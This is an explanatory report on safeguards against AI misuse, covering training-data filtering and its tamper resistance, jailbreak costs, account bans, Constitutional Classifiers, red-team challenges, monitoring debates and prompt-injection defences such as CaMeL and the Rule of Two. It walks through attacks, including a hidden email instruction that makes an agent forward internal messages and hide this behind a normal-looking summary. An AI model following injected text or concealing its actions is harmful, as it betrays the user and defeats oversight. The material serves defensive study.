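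This is much better evidence for a release decision than a refusal rate, but it left a narrow margin in biology. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI told METR it had set thresholds for the High level in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders could not check how close the model came.

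METR also pointed out that the threat model excluded attackers with more resources. A biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse. Wallace and colleagues list further gaps, including small training sets and simple software tools. They did not give the model the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

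OpenAI based its decision partly on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues warn that this reasoning can fail over a series of releases. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small while the total danger becomes severe.

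### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also try to limit what retraining could recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

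O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments). This attack took 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models substantially resisted it. Earlier safeguards were added after the main training, and attackers could usually undo them within several hundred steps.

An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run 100,000, so computation alone is a weak barrier. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to obtain. The attack used a collection of biology texts whose builders reported spending over $200,000 on it and its tests, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. But if such a collection leaks, later attackers can use it without paying for it.

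The filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, and the model still did about as well on biology as a similar model trained without that reduction. But thorough filtering tends to discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98 percent of the target documents, but 56 percent of what it removed was harmless. The paper favours confining dangerous knowledge to particular parameters during training so that the developer can delete them before release. Related methods have worked even when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples.

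Later experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. In their largest models, the filtering slowed the learning of medicine as much as cutting computation 7,000-fold would have. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the most capable models are much larger than those in the experiments.

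*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge during training. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) casts doubt on how much of this resistance comes from missing knowledge. The study trained the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* on biology questions. It also tested the filtered model after a change to its parameters that took little compute and did not affect its outputs. The table shows average accuracy over three runs of 293 training updates.

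| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with changed parameters | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The change removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions and more than halved it on new ones. Rosati and colleagues also slowed the unfiltered model's learning with a similar change, even though that model had seen all the data. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to retraining once attackers can make such changes.

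That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The experiment covered only 293 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in the original study, and a model can do well on training questions by memorising the answers. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering may still slow an attacker. They do establish that a model which lacks knowledge at release is not guaranteed to relearn it slowly, and they construct a simple model that contains no information about a task but learns it perfectly in one step. A developer who wants to rely on filtering should therefore test it against attackers who can change the parameters before retraining begins.

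### Supplying the knowledge from outside

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model to restore it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages from biology papers and asked questions about them, the models answered well. A further safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

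O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right text could read it without a model, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing if the text already contains usable instructions, but less so if the person can't understand it or needs help combining several sources and working out why an experiment failed. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting the model look things up with a browser. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

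Removing knowledge is therefore most useful when the information is also hard to find elsewhere, or when the model lacks the skill to apply it. It is less useful against behaviour that requires no special facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text can still produce insults, and they suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data.

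If a model has a dangerous ability that the developer can't remove, the remaining option is to keep the parameters private. The developer can then put filters and limits around the model and change them when they fail. O'Brien and colleagues suggest also filtering dangerous knowledge out of a private model's training data and connecting the model to a specialised database only for trusted users. All of this depends on protecting the parameters from theft, because a thief would have the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model.

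Withholding one model protects people only until someone releases another with the same ability. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind private ones. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level, and call for investment in making society more resilient to biological and cyber threats. Software companies can use the delay to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable models. Synthetic DNA companies can screen orders, which could stop a dangerous purchase whichever model the customer used.

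## Attackers with limits: raising the cost and detecting attempts

A developer that keeps its model's parameters private can see what people ask the model, slow them down and close their accounts. Most people who attack such a model have little time, ordinary skills and few accounts. They may give up before they break a safeguard, or the developer may notice them first.

### Bans, new accounts and identity checks

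Suppose an attacker needs 200 attempts to find a working jailbreak, and each attempt carries a 2 percent chance that the developer notices and closes the account. The chance that one account survives all 200 attempts is 0.98^200, or about 2 percent. But an attacker who loses an account still remembers what the earlier attempts revealed. If new accounts are free, the attacker can keep opening them and will lose about four before succeeding, since each lasts 50 attempts on average.

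Bans are more effective if they also undo the attacker's progress. The developer could study the closed account's requests and retrain the filter to block similar ones. If that forced the attacker to start again each time, they would need a single account that lasts for 200 attempts, and finding one would take about 57 accounts on average.

The developer can also make accounts hard to get. If opening one requires a passport, an attacker with one passport has a 2 percent chance of finishing. But each attacker gets a separate chance, so with 100 attackers there is an 83 percent chance that at least one finishes. Attackers can also steal a verified customer's login, so the developer has to watch verified accounts too.

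Better filters and better detection help in roughly the same proportion. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b, an attacker with one account succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) · b).

If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of getting past the filter (p) and a 2 percent chance of leading to a ban (b), an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting past the filter before being banned. Making the filter ten times harder to get past reduces this to 2.4 percent, and so does making a ban ten times more likely.

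Rate limits give the developer more time to notice an attack. If a service suspends an account for the rest of the day after ten blocked requests, 200 attempts would take almost three weeks. Most honest users would never reach the limit, but filters tend to block the same people by mistake again and again. A virology student may trigger a weapons filter several times in an afternoon. Since attackers are rare, a developer who bans accounts automatically may mostly ban people with good reasons to ask.

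### A threat model for weapons

A three-week delay is longer relative to the plans of someone who wants a single answer than to those of someone planning a year-long project. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the project its safeguards are meant to stop. The company's policy requires Level 3 protections for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

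After consulting outside specialists, Anthropic concluded that these attackers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so getting past the filter once would achieve little. The main danger is a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed, especially one that anyone can find with an internet search. Anthropic considered it less likely that an attacker would develop a jailbreak on their own, buy one on the black market, misuse a vetted customer's exemption from the filters, or steal the model's parameters.

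The filters block requests and answers in real time. Slower, more powerful classifiers then search past traffic for jailbreaks, and contractors watch forums and black markets. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It expects it can fix many of these within one to ten days.

To test how well such fixes work, Anthropic took about 16,000 attack prompts from an earlier contest and split them by date. A language model wrote variations on the earlier half, and a classifier trained on these variations reduced the success rate of the later half from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. The new classifier took less than an hour to build, but it blocked 21.5 percent of the harmless questions in one set of advanced biology problems, up from 17.9 percent. The people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the new classifier, so an attacker who studies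 it may do better.

Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. How much protection this would give depends on how those days are spread over the year. Suppose an attacker needs twelve rounds of advice and must test each one in a laboratory before asking for the next. If jailbreaks work on a random 10% of days, the waiting alone takes about four months. If those days instead fall in a single five-week stretch, the attacker might get most of the help without waiting. An attacker who can write every question in advance needs a working jailbreak for only one day.

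Anthropic acknowledges this last possibility, that a novice might get most of the benefit from a plan the model writes in one sitting, then carry it out alone. The company thinks sustained advice is much more useful. It left short interactions out of its main analysis but accepts that its safeguards protect less well against these.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The filters Anthropic relies on start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. One example allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model uses the rules to write example requests and answers, which the developers then translate, rephrase and disguise in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on these examples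 to judge requests and another to judge answers. The second reassesses the answer with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, even though an answer needed only half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. One apparent success resulted from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

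The prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built a second version. It increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. However, the strongest evidence of robustness comes from the thousands of hours people spent trying to jailbreak the prototype, and the version that was practical to deploy had faced only automated tests.

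A public challenge in February 2025 tested the classifiers further. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) announcement, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

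Anthropic estimates that the four participants who finished needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. They were the most successful 1 percent of participants, so a typical attacker would need longer. Dividing everyone's time by the number who finished gives more than 900 hours per success. Somebody who copies a published method skips most of this work, but copying may still take some effort, because even participants who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth.

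The challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer contained enough correct detail, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the chemistry. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not have to catch anyone. Participants averaged about 900 chat exchanges each. If every exchange had carried the 2 percent risk of a ban in the example above, the average participant would have lost about 18 accounts.

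Answers that got past the classifiers were often worse than an unguarded model's. They averaged 4.8 points on the grader's scale, compared with 7.0 without safeguards. Anthropic notes that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so some could probably have scored higher. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored slightly better than the unguarded ones.

### A cheaper successor

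Of the first two classifiers, one checked only the request and the other only the answer. Later testers exploited this weakness, since an answer in code words could look harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and answer together.

This took more computation, so the final version first runs a linear probe, a simple formula that checks the numbers the model computes while writing its answer for signs of harmful content. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines both scores.

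The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious break is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious breaks | Attack queries | Real requests refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
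| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage, without probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two-stage, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running the model, assuming the older pair added about 24 percent, as the 2025 version did. In a trial in December 2025, the new system refused 0.05 percent of real requests. The rate reported a year earlier was 0.38 percent, but the older pair in this comparison had already come down to 0.073 percent.

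The evidence of greater robustness is weaker. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious break and no universal jailbreak, but one break is too few to rank the system reliably. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 breaks on average, with a 12 percent chance of one or none. The reward programme also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

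Detection could add much more protection than these tests measured. The one serious break of the final system took 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at the programme's average pace of 114 an hour. If each attempt had carried a 2 percent chance of a ban, the attacker would have lost nearly 70 accounts. At 0.1 percent, the attacker would still have lost three or four, which is a serious obstacle if each account requires a different passport.

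### How long experts need

Companies choose their own testers and methods, so outside measurements are a useful check. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons requests in both. This took them 10 minutes on the earlier system, because a publicly known method worked, and more than seven hours on the later one, which required a new method.

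The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Protection varied greatly between companies and subjects, depending on how much work the developer had put into safeguards. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. Biological weapons were among the best-defended subjects, so seven hours is a poor guide to how long it would take to get help with, for example, fraud.

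In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking and needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Comparing these six hours with the earlier seven doesn't show whether safeguards are getting stronger, because the two tests covered different subjects.

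Expert hours are also becoming a less useful measure as attackers automate the search. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can automate the search too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* safety overview reports that the company spent over 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks before releasing the model. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost over $1.4 million, far more than most attackers could spend.

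OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports robustness by the number of attempts an attacker gets. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Besides refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers and searches past traffic for abuse.

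### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

A developer still has to decide whether seven hours, or fifty, is enough. It helps to make a safety case, which the UK AI Security Institute defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In May 2025 the institute presented an example by Clymer and colleagues for safeguards against misuse. To use red-teaming results in such an argument, the developer has to estimate how many attackers would give up before reaching the measured level of effort.

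Suppose 50 people a year want a model's help with a weapon, and that the help would raise each person's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. Without safeguards, the model would cause one additional success a year. Suppose testers find that a jailbreak takes 50 hours, that only one attacker in ten would persist that long, and that the developer catches 80 percent of those who do. Then

50 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

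additional successes a year, or one every fifty years.

The developer can update this estimate when something changes. If a new technique cuts the work to six hours and half of the attackers would persist that long, the estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.1 a year. If the work still takes 50 hours but a public jailbreak is available one day in ten, and nobody gives up on those days, the estimate almost doubles, from 0.02 to 0.038 a year. It would rise further if attackers waited for those days, or if the developer were worse at catching people who use a ready-made method.

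Testing can supply the number of hours, but nobody has good data on how many people would try or how soon they would give up. In 2025, Anthropic declined to produce a figure of this kind because it thought no solid statistics supported one. It asked instead whether its safeguards put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. This avoids false precision but makes it harder to tell when an obstacle has become too small. A rough calculation can at least show which assumption matters most. In the first version of the example, raising the share of persistent attackers caught from 80 to 90 percent would halve the risk, and so would raising the share who give up from 90 to 95 percent.

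### Stronger models or better monitoring

When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the leading models, the AI safety researchers Aidan O'Gara and Ryan Greenblatt debated how much a developer could achieve with monitoring alone. O'Gara argued that catastrophic misuse, above all bioterrorism, was a good reason to work on models and filters that withstand attack. Attackers had found ways past the leading models, and a decade of research had produced few defences that lasted. A second AI system monitoring the first would not solve the problem if attackers could fool both. O'Gara cited a study in which researchers defeated all ten published methods they examined for detecting attacks on image classifiers.

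Greenblatt agreed with most of this but thought that developers could prevent catastrophic misuse without more robust models. Greenblatt assumed that a small team of non-experts would need hundreds or thousands of answers to build a biological weapon, and proposed removing advanced biology from the main model's training data and offering it in a separate model. Customers would have to show a passport and pay more to use that model. Several different AI monitors would score each request, and people would read the most suspicious ones. Anyone they caught would be permanently banned and reported to the police.

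The monitors could be quite poor. Suppose reviewers can read one harmless request in 1,000, and at that threshold the monitors catch only 5 percent of a skilled attacker's dangerous requests. Over 100 such requests, the chance of catching the attacker at least once is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4 percent.

If 200 people tried, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 70 percent. Greenblatt anticipated this and suggested requiring the developer to close the service or pay for more review whenever more than three police investigations are open.

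The 99.4 percent figure depends heavily on two assumptions. If the attacker needs only ten answers, the chance of detection falls to 40 percent. The calculation also treats each request as a fresh chance to catch the attacker, but a disguise that fools the monitors once will probably fool them again. In the extreme case, the monitors would catch 5 percent of attackers on their first request and never notice the others. To address this, Greenblatt proposed using monitors that differ from one another and keeping attackers from learning whether they had been noticed until they were banned.

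O'Gara replied that weak monitors would make the plan more expensive, because people would have to read more requests. If a customer paying $20 a month sends 300 requests and a reviewer earning $5 an hour spends 15 seconds on each, reading everything costs $6.25. Reading only one request in 1,000 would cost less than a cent. Greenblatt pointed out that high attack success rates in published research came from attackers who could keep adjusting their attacks, and that this plan would prevent such adjustment. O'Gara accepted that the monitors of the time could probably catch 5 percent of dangerous requests, but doubted that this would remain true as attacks improved and models began to accept images. Nobody had publicly built or tested such a system.

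O'Gara and Greenblatt disagreed less than it may seem. O'Gara thought robustness deserved at most 5 to 10 percent of AI safety research, and Greenblatt agreed that it would help. The later classifiers support part of each view. They show that a company can make a monitor much harder to fool, as O'Gara hoped, with drawbacks most companies could accept. But Anthropic also vets customers, searches past traffic and looks for stolen logins, and experts have still found jailbreaks.

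Real-time filters also conflict with one part of Greenblatt's plan, because attackers learn from every blocked request that an attempt failed. A monitor that only records requests doesn't alert the attacker, but it lets the harmful answer through. If a project needs dozens of answers, a developer might accept some leaks in exchange for a better chance of identifying the person, but this would be a mistake if one answer could do most of the damage.

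Greenblatt treated cybercrime separately. Many people already hack for a living, so a model not far better than them would do harm mainly by making their work cheaper. Keeping the damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal requests below 100,000, and the developer could estimate that number from random checks. Newer models weaken this argument. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A single undetected session with such a model might do damage that Greenblatt expected to take thousands of requests.

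Developers have responded by giving different users different access. OpenAI reserves its models' most sensitive biological and hacking abilities for trusted defenders, while Claude Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model when Anthropic's classifiers detect hacking requests. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, which works only if those users can't open new accounts.

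## Honest users and hostile content: prompt injection

Vetting customers and closing accounts can't stop someone who attacks an AI assistant by email, because that attacker doesn't need an account. The attacker's text reaches the model through the victim's account, so the company sees a customer in good standing making an ordinary request, and banning the account would punish the victim.

### From one email to a leak

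Suppose an office manager has an assistant that can read, search and send email for her. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) points out that the user of such an assistant has nothing to gain by attacking it, because she already has all the access it has. But anyone who knows her email address can add text to what the model reads, so the environment is mixed even though she is honest.

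Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. On the manager's assistant, a successful attack might go like this:

1. The manager asks for a summary of her unread email.
2. The software around the model fetches the messages, including the attacker's, and adds them to the text that contains her request.
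3. The model follows the hidden text and asks the software to search for internal messages.
4. The software runs the search and sends the results to the attacker, because the assistant has permission to do both.
5. The model writes a normal-looking summary, and the manager has no reason to check the log of its actions.

An attacker doesn't have to pick a specific victim. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

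A malicious email can also do damage long after it arrives. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Atlas, the company's browser agent, which can click and type on websites as its user would. An email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot has to make every attempt personally, but an attacker who plants an email gets another attempt whenever the user's request leads the agent to read it, so an assistant that goes through the whole inbox every morning gives the attacker another chance each day.

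### Instructions and data in one text

Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, but there may never be an equivalent fix for prompt injection. For this reason, David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that it is dangerous to assume the two are much alike, as many security professionals do.

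A website is open to SQL injection if it looks up a customer's order by pasting the customer's text into a database command. A malicious customer can type text that ends the lookup early and adds another command. The fix is to send the database a command with a blank in it and send the customer's text separately. Because databases handle commands and values differently, the database then treats that text only as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

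A language model has no built-in division between instructions and data. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to prioritise the user's instructions, but the marks are also tokens, and the right wording may overcome the training. Adaptive attacks have broken several defences of this kind.

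David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a program is a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using privileges that they lack themselves. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model, so they should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If they couldn't tolerate that, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

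This argument shows that nothing in a model's design guarantees the separation of instructions from data, but not how often that separation fails. Human assistants also receive instructions and data through the same eyes and ears, yet most would not send the company's files to a stranger because a letter told them to. Finding out how close models come to that standard requires experiments.

### Success rates in 2026

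Developers can train models to ignore injected instructions and add filters that catch them, both of which lower the attack success rate. They can also design the surrounding system so that the model can do little harm even if it follows an injected instruction. Published success rates mostly measure the effect of training and filters.

The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. It selected the attacks from public contests because they worked on many models. The injected instructions ask for irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, as Anthropic reported in September.

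| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent.

The success rate of attacks also depends on how an agent works. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 percent of the time after 15 attempts when agents operated a computer through its screen, compared with 0.3 percent in coding and zero when agents called tools directly. An assistant that opens webmail and clicks through it may therefore be more exposed than one that fetches messages with a software tool.

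The contrast was larger for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported in February that attacks on it never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a screen, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6 percent after about eight attempts. Retrying still helped a lot, but less than that, evidently because some scenarios were much harder than others.

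According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, in which the instructions come from outside content. The model therefore failed almost 300 times as often against indirect attacks.

A change to a benchmark can worsen a model's score even when the model stays the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0 percent after 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8 percent on an updated version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains much of the increase.

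Even the updated benchmark replays attacks that weren't written for the model being tested. Anthropic leaves out models that contest participants had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the figures a poorer guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. Google DeepMind's team of attacking agents tailored injections to Gemini 4 Argon and succeeded in 34 percent of scenarios within 320 attempts, although the agents tried only to make the model take harmless actions.

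### Why 1 percent can be too high

An assistant that misfiles one message in 100 is still useful. The manager can find the message and move it, and nobody is trying to get the most important messages misfiled.

Suppose an attacker emails a randomly chosen attack from the benchmark to each of 1,000 people whose assistants run on Fable 5.1. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, about one assistant will leak its user's messages. Sending each person 15 different attacks still costs almost nothing, and about ten assistants will then leak messages.

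An attacker who tests attacks first can compromise far more assistants. In Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1, five of 7,124 runs ended in a successful attack. As with the hospital's referral letters, an attacker could search privately for an attack that works and send only that one. In the replay experiment by Jain and colleagues, successful attacks worked again on the same model 67 percent of the time. At that rate, sending one such email to the same 1,000 people would compromise about 670 assistants. The 67 percent figure comes from other models, but even a tenth of that rate would mean 67 compromised assistants.

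Filters vary widely in how much they help. Anthropic uses one safeguard to check what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and its coding product adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. For Opus 4.6 operating a screen, safeguards reduced attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, older safeguards lowered the share of attacks that succeeded only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4 percent. The attacker could adapt and had 100 attempts in each environment, so the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher than 1.4 percent.

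### Designs that limit the damage

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection. They propose restricting agents so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six design patterns that apply this principle.

| Pattern | How it works | Main limitation |
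|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The model can't use what an action finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | An attacker can still change what goes into a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task has to divide into such answers |
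| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools | The second model's output may contain the attacker's text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | The model has to write the program before seeing the data |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The prompt can still influence the first action |

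Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file, an instruction hidden in one of them could make it send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice, which could happen with a fake invoice anyway.

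An assistant with only a few permitted actions can still be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one that can only search for files and move them, which an attacker could use to find confidential files and put them on a public network drive. The designer therefore has to consider what the permitted actions can do in combination.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. It also separates the model that plans from the model that reads outside text.

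Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John. A privileged model, which chooses the tools to use, receives only her request. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar entries, has a second model format them, and emails the result to John. The second model is quarantined, meaning it can read the entries but cannot use tools. Its output goes into a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without receiving its contents. Ordinary software then runs the program and fills in the values.

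An attacker might send the manager a calendar invitation with hidden text telling the assistant to forward her inbox. An ordinary assistant would read that text before choosing its next action, but CaMeL fixes the actions before reading it. Even if the quarantined model follows the hidden text completely, it can only write something different into the variable. The software won't forward the inbox because the program contains no step that does so.

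Outside text therefore cannot add actions or change their order. This guarantee doesn't depend on how often models follow injected instructions, so an attacker gains nothing by retrying. But it doesn't cover the contents of the planned actions, so the attacker could still change the schedule that John receives or add a request that seems to come from the manager.

The remaining risk is greater when outside text supplies an important detail. If the manager asks the assistant to send a report to the address given in an email, whoever wrote the email chooses where the report goes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that a quarantined model drafting a reply could hide private information in invisible characters. Even a careful reviewer might miss it.

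CaMeL records which data flows into each action. Software could use this record to stop private messages from going to an address that came from a stranger. It could also show the manager where an address came from when it asks her to approve an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think tracing data this way may make human approval more effective.

This design makes some tasks harder or impossible to complete. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. The program still has to be flexible enough to, for example, find out who the manager's regular collaborators are and then email each of them about her holiday. An assistant that answers questions from a database would lose more, because it could no longer notice that a result doesn't answer the question and try another query. If ten requests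 in 100 require the assistant to read something before deciding what to do, a strict version of this design will fail on those ten, and on any of the other 90 for which the model writes a faulty program.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

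- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check should approve what it does.

The manager's assistant has all three, and Meta describes three ways to fix a similar email agent. The first removes A by letting the agent read messages only from trusted senders. The manager would then have to deal with strangers' emails herself, and an attacker who took over a colleague's account could still get through. The second removes B by running the agent without private data, for example in a test environment. That prevents a leak, but an email assistant without access to the inbox is of little use.

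The third option, restricting C, is the most practical. The assistant can read everything but can send messages only to trusted recipients or after the manager has checked the draft. The exception for trusted recipients is risky. Beurer-Kellner et al. point out that letting an assistant email colleagues without review would keep data inside the organisation, but an attacker could still make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. The manager would be safer checking those drafts too.

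Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for example if users approve warnings without reading them. The rule also doesn't prevent less serious effects of injection, such as false information in a reply. A summary that leaves out a warning from the bank could do real damage even if the assistant can't send anything.

### Permissions that change with the task

The main objection to strict isolation is that it rules out much of what people want agents to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, for example, a request to answer an email by finding the information its sender wants in the user's recent messages. The assistant has to read a possibly hostile email, search private data and send a reply, so the task needs all three of Meta's properties. Meta accepts that its rule will fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that run in the background, where asking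 for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

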